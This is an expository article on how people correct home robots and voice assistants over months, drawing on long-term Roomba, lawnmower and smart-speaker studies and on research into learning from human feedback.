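# How people correct robots that live with them over months

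## What counts as a correction, and how life with a robot is studied

A domestic robot is a machine that does physical or social work in a home, such as cleaning floors, fetching objects or talking with a child, at least partly on its own. People who live with one for months sometimes find it doing things they do not want, and they stop it, scold it, change its settings or move the furniture. Researchers in human–robot interaction have recorded such responses since vacuum robots became popular in the 2000s. These records matter more now because engineers are building robots that learn from the people around them, and such a robot needs a way to infer what a person meant by stopping it.

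When a vacuum robot keeps driving into a home office where someone is trying to work, she can press its stop button or carry it back to the hall. If it responds to speech, she can tell it to leave. She can also mark the room as off limits in the app, or shut the door. She can ask someone else to deal with it, such as a partner, a teenager or the manufacturer's helpline, or she can put up with it and lift her feet.

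A *correction* is anything a person does to make a robot stop, undo or change what it is doing, now or in the future. Pressing the button, carrying the robot out, giving a spoken order and setting a rule in the app are all corrections. An *intervention* is a correction that a person makes while the robot is acting, by stopping it, pushing it or taking over control. Carrying the robot out is an intervention, but marking the room off limits the evening before is only a correction, because the robot is not acting at the time.

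The shut door is a *workaround*, a change to the home, the routine or the person's own behaviour so that the robot's fault no longer matters. The line between a workaround and a correction is a little fuzzy, since a shut door does keep the robot out, but the robot drives back in once somebody opens the door. A robot that learns would also learn very little from the shut door, because its sensors detect a closed door much like a wall.

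The resident probably wants a *constraint*, a rule that forbids some behaviour whatever else it would achieve. "Never enter the study" holds even when the study has the dirtiest carpet in the house. A mild dislike of noise is only a preference, because a dirty enough carpet could outweigh it.

A correction also has a *scope*, meaning the places, times, objects and people it is meant to apply to. When the resident carries the robot out of the study at three on a Tuesday afternoon, the same gesture could mean that she never wants it there, or not during working hours, or not during this phone call. It could apply to the vacuum robot but not the mopping robot, and it may not hold for her partner, who may want the study cleaned.

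The spoken order in the same scene is *explicit feedback*, a signal a person gives to teach or direct the robot. Lifting her feet is at most *implicit feedback*, evidence of a person's wishes from behaviour, including silence, that isn't meant as teaching. She may lift them because she doesn't mind the robot or because she has given up on it.

### The robots, and which of them can learn

Robot vacuum cleaners have the longest record in homes. The Roombas of the 2000s kept no map from one run to the next, so carrying one out of a room taught it nothing. Later models with maps let the owner draw a forbidden zone, but the robot does not infer the zone from being carried out of it.

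Companion robots talk and play with people and give them reminders. A typical one is Qrobot, a desktop robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a screen of about 1.44 inches. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes an eight-week home trial of Qrobot with autistic children. Users mostly give it spoken commands, and it answers aloud. The obvious way to correct such a robot is to give it another command.

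Assistive arms do physical tasks for people with disabilities. Some are mounted on a wheelchair, while others, called mobile manipulators, have a wheeled base and can go to another room. The user usually steers, so a correction is just the next movement of the controls. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, spent twelve days in the home of a man with paralysed limbs, who controlled a mobile manipulator with fabric sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms. Unintended motions were rare, small and easy for him to correct. The researchers retrained the software that recognised his gestures, typically twice a day, but it learned only what his muscle signals meant, not what he wanted the robot to avoid.

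Robot arms are also the usual platform for *learning from demonstration*, training a robot by showing it how to do a task, often by moving its arm by hand. The person's input does change the robot's later behaviour, but so far this happens mostly in laboratories.

Household humanoids and other general-purpose robots are the newest kind of home robot. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the company 1X's humanoid, NEO, to reach American homes at the end of 2026, at first with operators steering it. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as on sale for $20,000 and controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Such control of a robot by a person at a distance is called *teleoperation*. It complicates the idea of a correction, because a resident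 who tells the robot to leave the room may be talking to a stranger who fully understands the request. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, presents a cheaper humanoid, the Nori A3, which learns tasks and which its owner can customise.

Memo, a laundry-folding robot from the American company Sunday, adapts to a household without learning anything from it. Residents choose in an app how it should sort more than twenty kinds of clothing into four piles. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, the model that runs the robot takes these choices as an input, and its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) do not change. New behaviours come from the company, through what Sunday calls an in-house iteration loop. A resident who wants the socks in another pile therefore changes a setting, much like marking a forbidden zone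 on a vacuum robot's map.

How people teach robots at home is hard to study because the robots they have lived with longest learn the least.

### Looking into homes

A *longitudinal field study* follows the same people and robot in ordinary surroundings at several points in time. Researchers cannot watch a home continuously for months, so they rely on visits, interviews, diaries and the robot's own logs. Logs have the advantage of not depending on memory. The review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to log errors from the outset, including missed dockings, network drops and the time a robot takes to recover. But these logs cover only what the robot registers, so they can include every press of the stop button and still miss that someone shut a door to keep the robot out.

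In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) did the most to work out what such methods can and cannot catch. They gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance, and scheduled five visits to each: about a week before the robot arrived, on delivery, and two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out before its last visit, which left 149 visits in total. The sample was highly educated, with 46 of the 48 participants holding a college or graduate degree.

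At the first visit, the residents drew a plan of their home and highlighted where they meant to run the Roomba. At later visits, they highlighted where they had run it. One household had expected the robot to largely replace its vacuuming but ended up using it to clean odd spots. This is probably the best method in the set for studying corrections, because a room that is no longer highlighted is evidence that the residents narrowed where the robot works. The plans do not show how they did so, such as whether somebody shut a door or stopped carrying the robot upstairs.

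Other parts of the method failed. The researchers had wanted residents to log their experiences with a disposable camera or a scrapbook, but abandoned this after four households, in which only one person had logged anything, using their own diary. The others forgot, explaining that it was hard to remember a camera at every cleaning. Inviting participants to send an email when something unusual happened worked better, and seven did so. Diaries may still work for studies much shorter than six months. *ELLA* (2026), which studied a storytelling robot for eight days in each of ten children's homes, asked parents to keep a daily diary and sent them a reminder on day four.

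By the two-month visit, participants were struggling to describe their routines with the robot from memory. Sung and colleagues concede that the longer gap between visits accounts for some of this, but participants also said they now thought about the robot less. One compared it to her refrigerator and microwave, whose use she did not keep track of either. If people cannot recall how often they ran the robot, we should put very little trust in their count of how often they lifted it off a rug.

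Politeness also distorted the answers. Participants tended to dwell on the robot's good points, perhaps because they associated it with the visitors who had brought it. Some felt guilty about neglecting it and described what they should have done. To draw out complaints, the researchers gave people a cartoon of two friends talking and asked them to fill in the speech bubbles. They also interviewed household members together, so that a husband or wife could dispute the other's account.

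The researchers could have modified the Roombas to record their own use, but chose not to, at first because they wanted to keep the product as sold. They were later glad of this choice because participants thought of logging as invasive. When one woman's robot broke and the researchers asked her to try fixing it herself, she replied angrily that every household had received "a Roomba preprogrammed to fail". She was wrong, but her suspicion would have been much harder to answer if the researchers had altered the robots.

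### The novelty effect, and how long is long enough

A *novelty effect* is behaviour that appears because a device is new and fades as it becomes familiar. In the Atlanta homes, for example, children were excitedly switching the Roomba on at two weeks but had stopped by two months. On a card listing things people do with the robot, most households ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at the final visit. One household went from ten of the card's eleven activities at two weeks to none at six months, not even cleaning.

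Sung and colleagues concluded that a study of domestic robots needs at least two months, because habits changed more between the two-week and two-month visits than in the four months after that. This is a rule of thumb based on one product, the Roomba, and one household began using it regularly only in the fifth month, when they took it to a cottage. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), on a navigation robot for blind people, still treats the proper length of a longitudinal study as an open question.

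People's habits had settled by two months, but after that they reported more technical problems and changed how they coped with them. This matters more for corrections than the settling of habits does, because problems are what people correct. A study that ended at eight weeks would cover the routine but miss much of the trouble.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence on how people correct robots comes in three grades, and they answer different questions.

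Studies that follow robots for *months in homes* give the best evidence of what people do unprompted. They include the Atlanta study and a later Swiss study of Roombas in family homes. The samples are small, much of the data is self-reported, and most of the robots could not learn.

*Repeated laboratory sessions* bring the same people back to the same robot several times. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a study in which people who care for older adults, and have no background in robotics, teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a Georgia Tech research house. On the last visit, the carers invent their own tasks. The researchers will measure how well the robot performs, how far this differs from the carers' opinion of its performance, and how much trust and workload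 the carers report. No results are available yet. Researchers can record every movement of the arms in sessions like these, but they can't observe the ordinary difficulties of living with a robot, because the carers leave after each visit and the robot never gets in the way of their daily routines.

*Logs of other long-lived systems* cover software that people used and corrected for months, such as home voice assistants and Cobot, an agent that learned from the users of an online chat world. These logs can show how feedback rises or falls over time, but they are less useful for understanding how people correct a machine that can physically damage things. Long-term home studies are scarce even for voice assistants. *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024) cites a review that found only 21 longitudinal studies of voice assistants in older adults' homes.

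Researchers routinely count corrections within a single experiment. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained, and the software logged every intervention. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) had people correct a robot through a series of changing situations, as a stand-in for long use. They watched the robot in simulation for safety and, like the participants in *Q-OIL*, did not live with it after correcting it.

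As of the end of 2026, few studies had counted how often people correct a learning robot at home over months. Most studies of social robots are too short to do so. *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a survey of robots for emotional well-being, found that 72 per cent of studies lasted a single session. Of the 20 field studies reviewed in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), 11 consisted of one interaction and only two took place in people's homes. Dementia studies tend to last longer. Most of the 26 studies in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) ran for four to twelve weeks, and the longest ran for nine months.

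The new home deployments are mostly short. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) left a robot with each family for about four days, and *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) did so for a week. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) report a six-week deployment of a robot that coached students through exercises for anxiety, but it had four participants, compared with 103 in their laboratory study. They say home deployments are difficult because a robot has to run with little supervision, work on other people's networks and recover from its own failures, and because somebody has to repair it.

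Sunday's figures for Memo, which 周 reported on 4 December 2026, come closest to a count of residents' corrections to a capable household robot, but they measure corrections by the company's staff. In 20 homes over several weeks, the robot carried out 121 folding tasks on 1,860 pieces of clothing, and remote operators were in control for 0.2 per cent of the task time. The figures do not include how often residents told the robot to stop or refolded a shirt themselves. Sunday was also updating the software about once a week, so even a fall in complaints would be hard to interpret, because the residents might have adapted to the robot or Sunday might have fixed it.

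## What people do when the robot gets it wrong

Someone who lives with a robot has to notice a fault, decide whether it matters and choose a remedy. People mostly seem to choose the easiest remedy available. No home study has tested this sequence directly, but it fits what owners of vacuum robots and robot lawnmowers have told researchers, and it helps to explain why a robot could learn so little from most of what people do about its faults.

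### From fault to remedy

People often run cleaning robots while they are out, which makes faults harder to notice. For *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (2013), Fink, Bauwens and colleagues gave Roombas to nine Swiss households and followed them for six months. Most participants found the robot noisy and decided to run it while they were out. In the first days, one man often came home from work to find it stuck. By then it was too late to stop the robot, and he had to work out what had trapped it.

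People also judge the robot by different things. When the researchers asked participants why they thought the robot was or wasn't intelligent, men more often mentioned that it detected stairs and recharged itself, while women, who ran it most, mentioned the dirt it left behind.

People can disagree about whether a robot's limitation is a problem. Two of the Swiss homes had door sills that the Roomba could not cross. One family felt this made the robot less usable, but a woman in the other home said it made the robot easy to keep in the kitchen. A log of failed attempts to cross the sill would have shown the same event in both homes.

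How people respond to a robot's mistake depends partly on how often they would have to repeat the fix. Suppose clearing the chairs out of the way takes two minutes before each run, and rearranging the room for good takes an hour. Rearranging saves time overall after 30 runs, so it makes sense for someone who expects to run the robot daily for years, but not for someone already thinking of giving it up.

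How people respond also depends on who can reach the controls. In The Irish Times' *I have issues with the robot that cuts my parents grass* (2023), a columnist on the lawn describes a robot mower that keeps coming back to the same patch of grass. The writer texts to ask someone to stop it through the app, gets no reply and stomps indoors. The column is comic, but walking away is a real remedy, and the mower could not detect that it had driven anyone off the lawn. Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021), in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, found similar behaviour in two of the 24 Danish households they studied. One partner would text the other, who was out, to ask for the robot to be started, even though both had the app.

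### Nine households around Lausanne

Fink and colleagues took much of their study design from the Atlanta study, including its schedule of five visits. The nine households had 30 members, half of them children. The households included a single man who programmed in his spare time, a 71-year-old woman with a dog and two tortoises, and a family with four children. The researchers recruited only people who were interested in having a robot, so the results should, if anything, be more favorable to the robot than those from typical households. One family moved abroad after five months and missed the last visit.

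Participants kept paper diaries of their cleaning for ten days before each of the last two visits. Over the whole study they recorded 634 cleaning tasks, using the Roomba for 193 and an ordinary vacuum cleaner for 65. They ran the robot much more in the early weeks than later.

The most useful figure on corrections is the length of the robot's runs. Of the 141 runs with a usable duration, about a third lasted 15 minutes or less, which Fink and colleagues attribute to people stopping the robot by hand instead of letting it finish and drive back to its charger. They are probably right about many of these runs, since most participants wanted to use the robot like their old vacuum cleaner, with a single pass over each spot, and expected it to finish sooner. But the diaries give only durations, and no one logged button presses. Some runs may have been short because the robot got stuck or because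 someone used its "spot" function on a patch of crumbs.

Even a definite press of the stop button wouldn't show why the person pressed it. If someone stopped the robot after 15 minutes to answer the phone, a robot that learned from these presses could easily learn to clean for only 15 minutes.

Some people limited where the robot went before it had made any mistake. The bathroom accounted for 35 per cent of the ordinary vacuum cleaner's uses, more than any other place, but only 2 per cent of the robot's. Participants explained that wet spots on the floor might damage the machine. The 71-year-old woman feared that the robot would leave marks on her Persian carpets, so she ran it only in the kitchen. Another woman tried it once in the room where she painted and found that it disturbed the mood. In effect, each of these homes had a limit on where the robot could go, and the only sign of it was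 that nobody started the robot in those places.

The robot also tended to drop dust or get stuck when it drove from a hard floor onto a carpet, and not everyone was willing to move the carpet. Fink and colleagues noticed that people who lived alone found changes like this easier, because in a larger household everyone had to agree.

Three households kept changing how they used the robot until they seemed to have found the best way. The single man, one of the three, made his flat safe for the robot in about a week by removing whatever it got stuck on, though he still lifted his coffee table onto the sofa and cleared away the chairs throughout the six months. According to Fink and colleagues, the other households were unwilling to make the effort and gave up trying to improve things after some disappointment.

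That account is a little too simple. One of the three households that experimented, a couple with a toddler, had hoped to run the robot at night so that the child would not play with it while it worked, but the noise woke the parents upstairs. They switched to running it when they went out for a walk, but still stopped using it altogether. A family that the researchers did not list among the three bought covers for its television cables and made the robot part of its routine.

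By the end, the researchers counted three households as *adopters*, who had made the robot part of their routine and could not imagine living without it. Four were *users*, who ran it now and then, and two were *rejecters*, who had stopped using it. *Will Your Household Adopt Your New Robot?* (Bauwens and Fink, 2012), a shorter account of the same study, reports that these groups were already visible after two weeks and did not change afterwards.

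The participants also rated the robot out of seven at each visit:

| | Before use | First trial | Two weeks | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Impact on the household | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Only 15 people gave ratings every time, and they did so in front of their families, so small differences mean little. Still, people continued to find the robot easy to operate even as they came to see it as less useful, so a better stop button would not have prevented the decline. The households that later rejected the robot also had the highest overall impression of it at the start, 5.7 compared with 4.5 for those that later adopted it, so some of what they experienced as a fault was probably the Roomba falling short of the robot they had imagined.

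### Rearranging the home

*Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) reports that all the Atlanta households planned to run their Roombas everywhere indoors before the robots arrived. The Roombas then broke a full-length mirror, swallowed toys and damaged furniture. People were fairly forgiving at first because they mistakenly thought the robot was still learning its way around, but they took steps to keep the accidents from happening again.

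Some of these steps lasted for one run, such as folding up a rug, picking up clutter or blocking the way with toy cars. Others were permanent, as when one household put a book under a lamp so that the robot would not get stuck climbing the base, and another cut the tassels off a rug. By the sixth month, people folded rugs and put away wires out of habit before each run. They had also limited the robot to a smaller area, typically one room at a time. A household that had marked all three floors on its plan ended up running the robot only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen.

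Jodi Forlizzi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already seen some of this in a year-long study of six families in Pennsylvania. According to the National Science Foundation's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, she gave some families a Roomba and others a stick vacuum with similar cleaning power. Some of the Roomba families decided it was worth keeping clutter off the floor to have a machine that could clean under the furniture. None of the families with the stick vacuum changed their routines. Six families are too few to prove much, but this is one of the only comparisons available, and it suggests that people rearrange their homes because the vacuum drives itself, not just because it is new.

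A family with many fringed rugs told Forlizzi that the robot "was not designed for this kind of house". Most gardens are not designed for robot lawnmowers either, and all 13 lawnmower owners in the Danish study had altered theirs. Some had sunk the trampoline into the ground, and others had removed flower beds, replaced grass with tiles or put up fences to keep the mower out of a lake. Schneiders and colleagues also cite Guri Verne's study of her own robot mower. Having the mower left her with less gardening but more engineering and electrical work, and the layout of her garden changed in ways she had not foreseen.

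Danish owners removed door thresholds that their robots couldn't climb and bought longer legs for a couch. One couple who borrowed a robot for ten days started checking the flats they viewed for thresholds and small corners, and rented one that suited a robot.

Once the tassels are gone, the robot stops getting tangled, and its logs would show fewer errors with no change in its software. A learning system trained on those logs could treat that drop as evidence that its own handling of rugs had improved. The mistake would become apparent in the next house. One enthusiast took his Roomba to his parents' home to show it off and became very protective of it, because their floors were full of things that could jam it. He was one of 30 people recruited from an online Roomba forum and interviewed by phone or email for *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007). Twenty-seven of the 30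 had changed their homes for the robot, and one had replaced a refrigerator so that the robot could fit underneath.

### Barriers and no-go zones

Putting up a barrier is often less work than rearranging a room, and it confines the robot even if the robot doesn't understand it. Swiss children built walls out of furniture and other obstacles to keep the Roomba out of some places or inside others, although they soon lost interest. One Danish owner's robot could drive into the bathroom but not out again, so the owner shut the door before every run.

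Some Roombas came with a barrier, a small device that sent out an infrared beam the robot would not cross. It was probably the closest thing in these homes to an explicit rule about where the robot could go. But several Swiss participants had trouble with it, and Bauwens and Fink describe a sporadic user who would have benefited from the barriers but was unwilling to learn how they worked.

Owners of later models can draw forbidden zones, usually called *no-go zones*, in an app, which removes the need for extra hardware and most of the fiddling. The robot that Schneiders and colleagues lent to three households had this feature, and all 24 households in the study used their robot's official app. The researchers did not count how many people drew zones or how many later moved or deleted them, and the earlier Roomba studies could not have done so because those robots kept no maps. Manufacturers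 could presumably get both figures from their apps, and the figures would be more informative about lasting constraints than most interviews are.

A no-go zone is at least a correction that the robot can store, but it records only the exact place to avoid, without the reason. If someone draws a zone around a fringed rug and later sells the rug, the robot will keep avoiding the bare floor until the owner remembers to update the map. An unchanged zone may therefore still suit the household, or everyone may have forgotten it.

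### Giving up

When every remedy is too much trouble, people stop using the robot. This is the last form of correction, and by the broad definition it is very effective, because it stops the unwanted behaviour now and in future. But it also means the robot can no longer learn what was wrong.

People give up for very different reasons. Before his Roomba arrived, one Atlanta man told the researchers that he would rather not have a robot if he had to clear wires off the floor for it. The robot had no way to take this condition into account. He found that he had to pick up clutter before each run, and he quit using it after a few tries.

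Another Atlanta household was happy with the cleaning but gave up on the robot after five months of frequent breakdowns. If the household numbers match across the two papers on the study, this was the home of the woman who accused the researchers of giving her a robot designed to fail. She had been fond of it at first. Sung and colleagues report that she emailed them the day after delivery to say she was changing its name from Andreas to Ricky.

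In Switzerland, a member of one of the two households that rejected the robot told Bauwens and Fink, "I clean faster and better than Roomba." Another person who rejected it complained that it moved in an uncoordinated way and said, "We don't trust it fully." The adopters had seen the same wandering but came to tolerate it. Fink and colleagues report that the 71-year-old woman stopped using the robot completely after about three months, though they still class her among the sporadic users. She had still grown attached to it. Before going on holiday, she phoned the researchers because she felt it might lack attention, and asked whether she should lend it to a neighbour.

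So people give up robots even when they like them, find them easy to use or think they clean well. In the robot's data, each of these cases appears as a long gap between runs, and so does a holiday. The gap may also end, as it did in the Atlanta household that took to its Roomba in the fifth month.

### Contentment or resignation

People may move furniture because they like the robot and don't mind helping it, or because they have stopped expecting it to improve.

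Some owners are happy to do the chores that a robot vacuum creates. Forum members whom Sung and colleagues interviewed in 2007 said that picking things up off the floor was no burden. They saw it as a token of appreciation for the robot's hard work, and some called it the least they could do. A Danish owner found unclogging the robot far more satisfying than vacuuming. Schneiders and colleagues report that none of their 24 participants came close to calling the exchange of old chores for new ones a bad deal. A 71-year-old woman was glad to have moved a stack of old magazines that the robot kept bumping into, because she had been meaning to do it for ages.

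The 2007 interviews and the study by Schneiders and colleagues probably missed most people who had put their robot in a cupboard after a month. The 2007 interviewees spent their free time on a Roomba forum, and the researchers picked them for their enthusiasm. Schneiders and colleagues found many of their participants through Facebook groups for robot owners. Studies that gave people robots and kept visiting, whether or not they used them, are a fairer test, and their results are less positive. Six of the nine Swiss households did not find the robot useful. The four that used it occasionally all said they would not buy one but wanted to keep it. That looks more like indifference to a free gift than contentment or resignation.

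But the gloomy reading, that workarounds are a sign of resignation, doesn't fit the Swiss homes very well either. If it were right, the disappointed households should have made the most workarounds, and Bauwens and Fink report nearly the opposite. All three adopters either had a home that already suited the robot or changed it to suit the robot. One of them spent a Sunday afternoon fixing his Wi-Fi box to the wall. Bauwens and Fink report that none of the other households did anything similar, though judging by the magazines, this is slightly overstated. The people who didn't adapt their homes had good reasons. One kept her sculptures and piles of books on the floor, and others liked to eat in the living room and leave their trays there.

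Whether a workaround expands or shrinks the area a robot cleans may hint at how much people still expect of it. Removing a door threshold or lifting cables lets the robot clean more of the home, and people are unlikely to go to that trouble for a machine they have given up on. Shutting doors or keeping the robot in the kitchen gives it less to do, as one would expect from people who have lowered their hopes. There are exceptions, such as the woman who was happy for a door sill to keep the robot in her kitchen.

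People can also be content with a robot and still dislike its faults. Several of the Danish households were happy with their robot but wanted one that adapted to them, so that they would no longer have to leave the room or pause the television when it started cleaning. A workaround shows that the owner thought the robot was worth the trouble at the time, but the owner may still have minded the fault.

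The most direct way to test the two readings would be to fix the fault and see whether people drop the workaround. Researchers could give half the households an update that lets the robot cross fringed rugs or find its way out of the bathroom, tell them about it, and record who puts the rug back or leaves the door open. Households that leave the door open had only been putting up with the problem, while those that keep it shut probably wanted the robot out of the bathroom anyway, so their workaround had concealed a constraint on where it could go.

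No study has done this with home robots, but two cases from the Swiss visits roughly approximate it. The 71-year-old woman kept her magazines put away because she liked the extra space. Although the single man was the most committed robot owner in the study, he spent six months lifting his coffee table onto the sofa before each run and, presumably, putting it back afterwards. He plainly wanted it on the floor. Researchers could record the date of each such change and compare the number of runs before and after it to see whether use held steady or began to decline once people had adapted. They would also need to ask each person privately what they still disliked, since it is hard to admit to having given up on the robot in a family interview with the people who supplied it.

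## The words, gestures and touches people use

When people correct a robot by speaking to it, pushing it or changing its settings, it usually receives only part of what they mean. It can learn nothing when someone instead lifts a coffee table onto the sofa, out of its way. The best evidence of what gets lost in corrections comes from studies that followed smart speakers in people's homes for four to twenty weeks. People don't push smart speakers or demonstrate tasks to them, so most of the evidence on gesture and demonstration comes from controlled studies and one office.

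The resident whose vacuum robot keeps driving into her study could correct it in at least nine ways:

| Form | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal ("no", "stop") | Something is wrong now | What is wrong, and what to do instead |
| Repeated or reworded command | The last response missed the point | Whether the words or the action were at fault |
| Scolding or praise | How she feels, and how strongly | Which action she means |
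| Reason ("I'm on the phone") | Why, and roughly until when | Whether it also applies to the next call |
| Standing rule ("never come in here") | The place and the duration | Exceptions, and whether her partner agrees |
| Pointing | Which object or place | What to do about it |
| Push | A direction, immediately | Whether she minds the place, the speed or the noise |
| Fresh demonstration | One acceptable way to do the task | Which details matter |
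| App setting | An exact rule that the robot can store | The reason, and when the rule should lapse |

### Saying it again

For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues collected a month of recordings from each of five households with an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that responds to the name Alexa. Their recorder kept the minute before and the minute after anyone said "Alexa", so it also captured what people said to each other.

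One paper describes a Mother's Day dinner at which Susan, the mother, tried to start a music quiz on Alexa and failed, as did the father. When their daughter Emma tried, Alexa offered a radio station instead. Emma said "no" three times and Alexa dropped the suggestion, but the family still had no quiz. Her refusal worked as well as it did because Alexa had asked a yes-or-no question, which made it clear what she was refusing. When someone shouts "no" at a moving robot, there is no such question to show what they are refusing.

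Other refusals at the table weren't meant for the machine. Susan's son Liam answered her plan with a long "no". Later, when Emma said "Alexa" to put on some music, Susan told her "no hold on a minute". A household robot that stopped at every "no" would have stopped both times.

The family then tried to start a different quiz. Susan told Alexa to "set us a family quiz", Emma tried a slightly shorter version, and Liam added "please". Porcheron and colleagues think the trouble was probably the word "set", which all three used. Alexa replied that it couldn't answer their question, though nobody had asked one, so its replies gave them no reason to drop the word. The father left out the verb, then tried "enable", and Alexa offered a quiz. Four people had made five attempts at the same correction, and the useful information was in one changed word. People were laughing by the third attempt, so a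 system that counted five separate complaints would also have misjudged the mood.

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues followed nine German families for five weeks in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (2022). When an exchange went wrong, family members most often tried to repair it by rewording their request. For every 100 requests in these failed exchanges, they reworded about 11 times, repeated themselves about twice and changed their pronunciation or volume 1.5 times. They gave up on more than five times as many failed exchanges as they repaired. Families that gave up more often were less satisfied with the device, while successful repairs made no measurable difference to satisfaction. Nine families are too few to settle either point.

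In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) found instead that repetition was the most common response, with 373 cases in four weeks of data from 15 older adults' homes. Older people may repeat themselves more, but the two teams may also have defined repeating and rewording differently. Speakers also seem unsure of the difference. German parents who said they often repeated a request belonged to families that reworded more, and Mavrina and colleagues suspect that people think of a small change in wording as saying the same thing again. A robot that heard "leave the study" and then "go to the hall" would likewise have to work out whether these were two attempts at one command or two commands.

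How well people repair a misunderstanding depends on what they can find out about it. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let’s Work on Your Communication Skills*, the researcher Beneteau, who has studied how parents and children make these repairs together, explains that a reply such as "I'm not sure" gives no hint of what went wrong, whereas a wrong action does. Two German children asked Alexa for the most agile (*gelenkigste*) animal in the world and heard about the most venomous (*giftigste*) one, because it had confused the two words. They took turns, reworded the question and once asked it more loudly, then gave up after eight requests. Alexa's wrong answers were harmless, but a robot that acts on a misunderstanding may give people the same sort of clue by putting the wrong box out with the rubbish.

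### Reasons and rules

People also correct machines by explaining themselves. A 73-year-old woman in the study by Mahmood and colleagues told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, apparently expecting the reminder to stop ringing. When it kept ringing, she repeated herself, tried "Cancel medicine" and finally silenced it with "Cancel the alert". In 69 of 88 failed exchanges about reminders, someone was trying to stop one that was ringing, often by saying "Thank you" or "I got it".

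Her first attempt was the most informative of the three. It gave the reason for stopping the reminder and implied that it should ring again when the next dose was due. "Cancel medicine" did not imply this, and Alexa responded by asking when the event she wanted to delete was scheduled. Because Alexa could not handle a request to silence the reminder only until the next dose, the woman tried one that might have removed it altogether.

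An assistant can fail to follow a standing rule even when the user states its scope outright. In *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) installed a program on Google Home speakers that asked older adults whether they had taken their medicines. Seven pairs of people used it for 20 weeks. Each pair was a person with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between ordinary ageing and dementia, and their caregiver, usually a spouse. One caregiver asked for a reminder "after an hour every day", but the assistant gave it only that day.

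The caregiver had said how long the rule should hold, but the system lost that part. Across the study, 324 of 844 exchanges broke down, and 68 per cent of those breakdowns similarly involved something people expected the assistant to remember from earlier.

Sometimes people were not ready to answer yes or no. When the assistant asked one man whether he had taken his medicine, he said he probably had and would check with his wife. The assistant offered to set another reminder, but he had only wanted it to wait. People often want a robot to wait too, and that is hard to express with a stop button.

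### Praise, scolding and sarcasm

Scolding is familiar enough that two papers take their titles from it, the German study and *Hey Google, you're stupid* (2026), which is about conversational AI in family talk. A man in the study by Mahmood and colleagues called Alexa "a circular idiot" after it saved a note he didn't want and then misunderstood a question about aspartame. The insult clearly showed that he was fed up, but a learning system would still have to work out which of the two errors had prompted it.

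People reacted aloud to only 87 of the 632 errors in the data, although they noticed about 80 per cent of the breakdowns, judging by what they said or did next. They said "no" in response to 27 errors, interrupted 21 times, laughed 14 times, made negative comments ten times and thanked the machine six times. A robot that relied on angry voices to detect its mistakes would miss most of them.

A system that judged remarks by their words alone would also mistake some polite ones for praise. The man who called Alexa an idiot had earlier congratulated it on "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you". In the medication study, a man told the assistant, "thank you so much, young lady, for trying to understand me".

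Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that even sincere praise can mean several things. Their study was controlled and used a simulated robot, not one in a home. Eighteen people trained the robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. They could not give it orders and could only use a mouse to send it a score between −1 and +1 and to click on an object to show what the score was about. Sophie learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to high scores.

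On average, about 70 per cent of people's scores were positive. Most participants were already giving more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said they believed it would learn better that way. Another possible explanation is that people stopped punishing the robot because it didn't react immediately and seemed to ignore them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If people are trying to be encouraging, a robot should treat a lack of praise as mild criticism, but if they feel ignored, it should respond visibly when someone objects, for instance by undoing its last action, which the researchers planned to try next.

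Many people also used praise to steer what the robot did next. Fifteen of the 18 scored the bowl or the baking tray while it was still empty on the shelf. The researchers reasoned that a positive score for an empty bowl could only be guidance, such as "use this next". But Sophie's algorithm credited every score to the action Sophie had just taken. It estimated the value of each action in each situation, and after an action it moved that estimate 30 per cent of the way towards the value suggested by the result. If all the estimates were zero, a score of +1 for the bowl would raise the estimate for the robot's previous action by 0.3 and leave the estimate for picking up the bowl unchanged.

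Participants adapted to the robot. Many who had tried clicking on objects stopped, correctly concluding that it made no difference. Participants also sent more scores per action as training went on, which the researchers attribute to people noticing that their feedback was helping.

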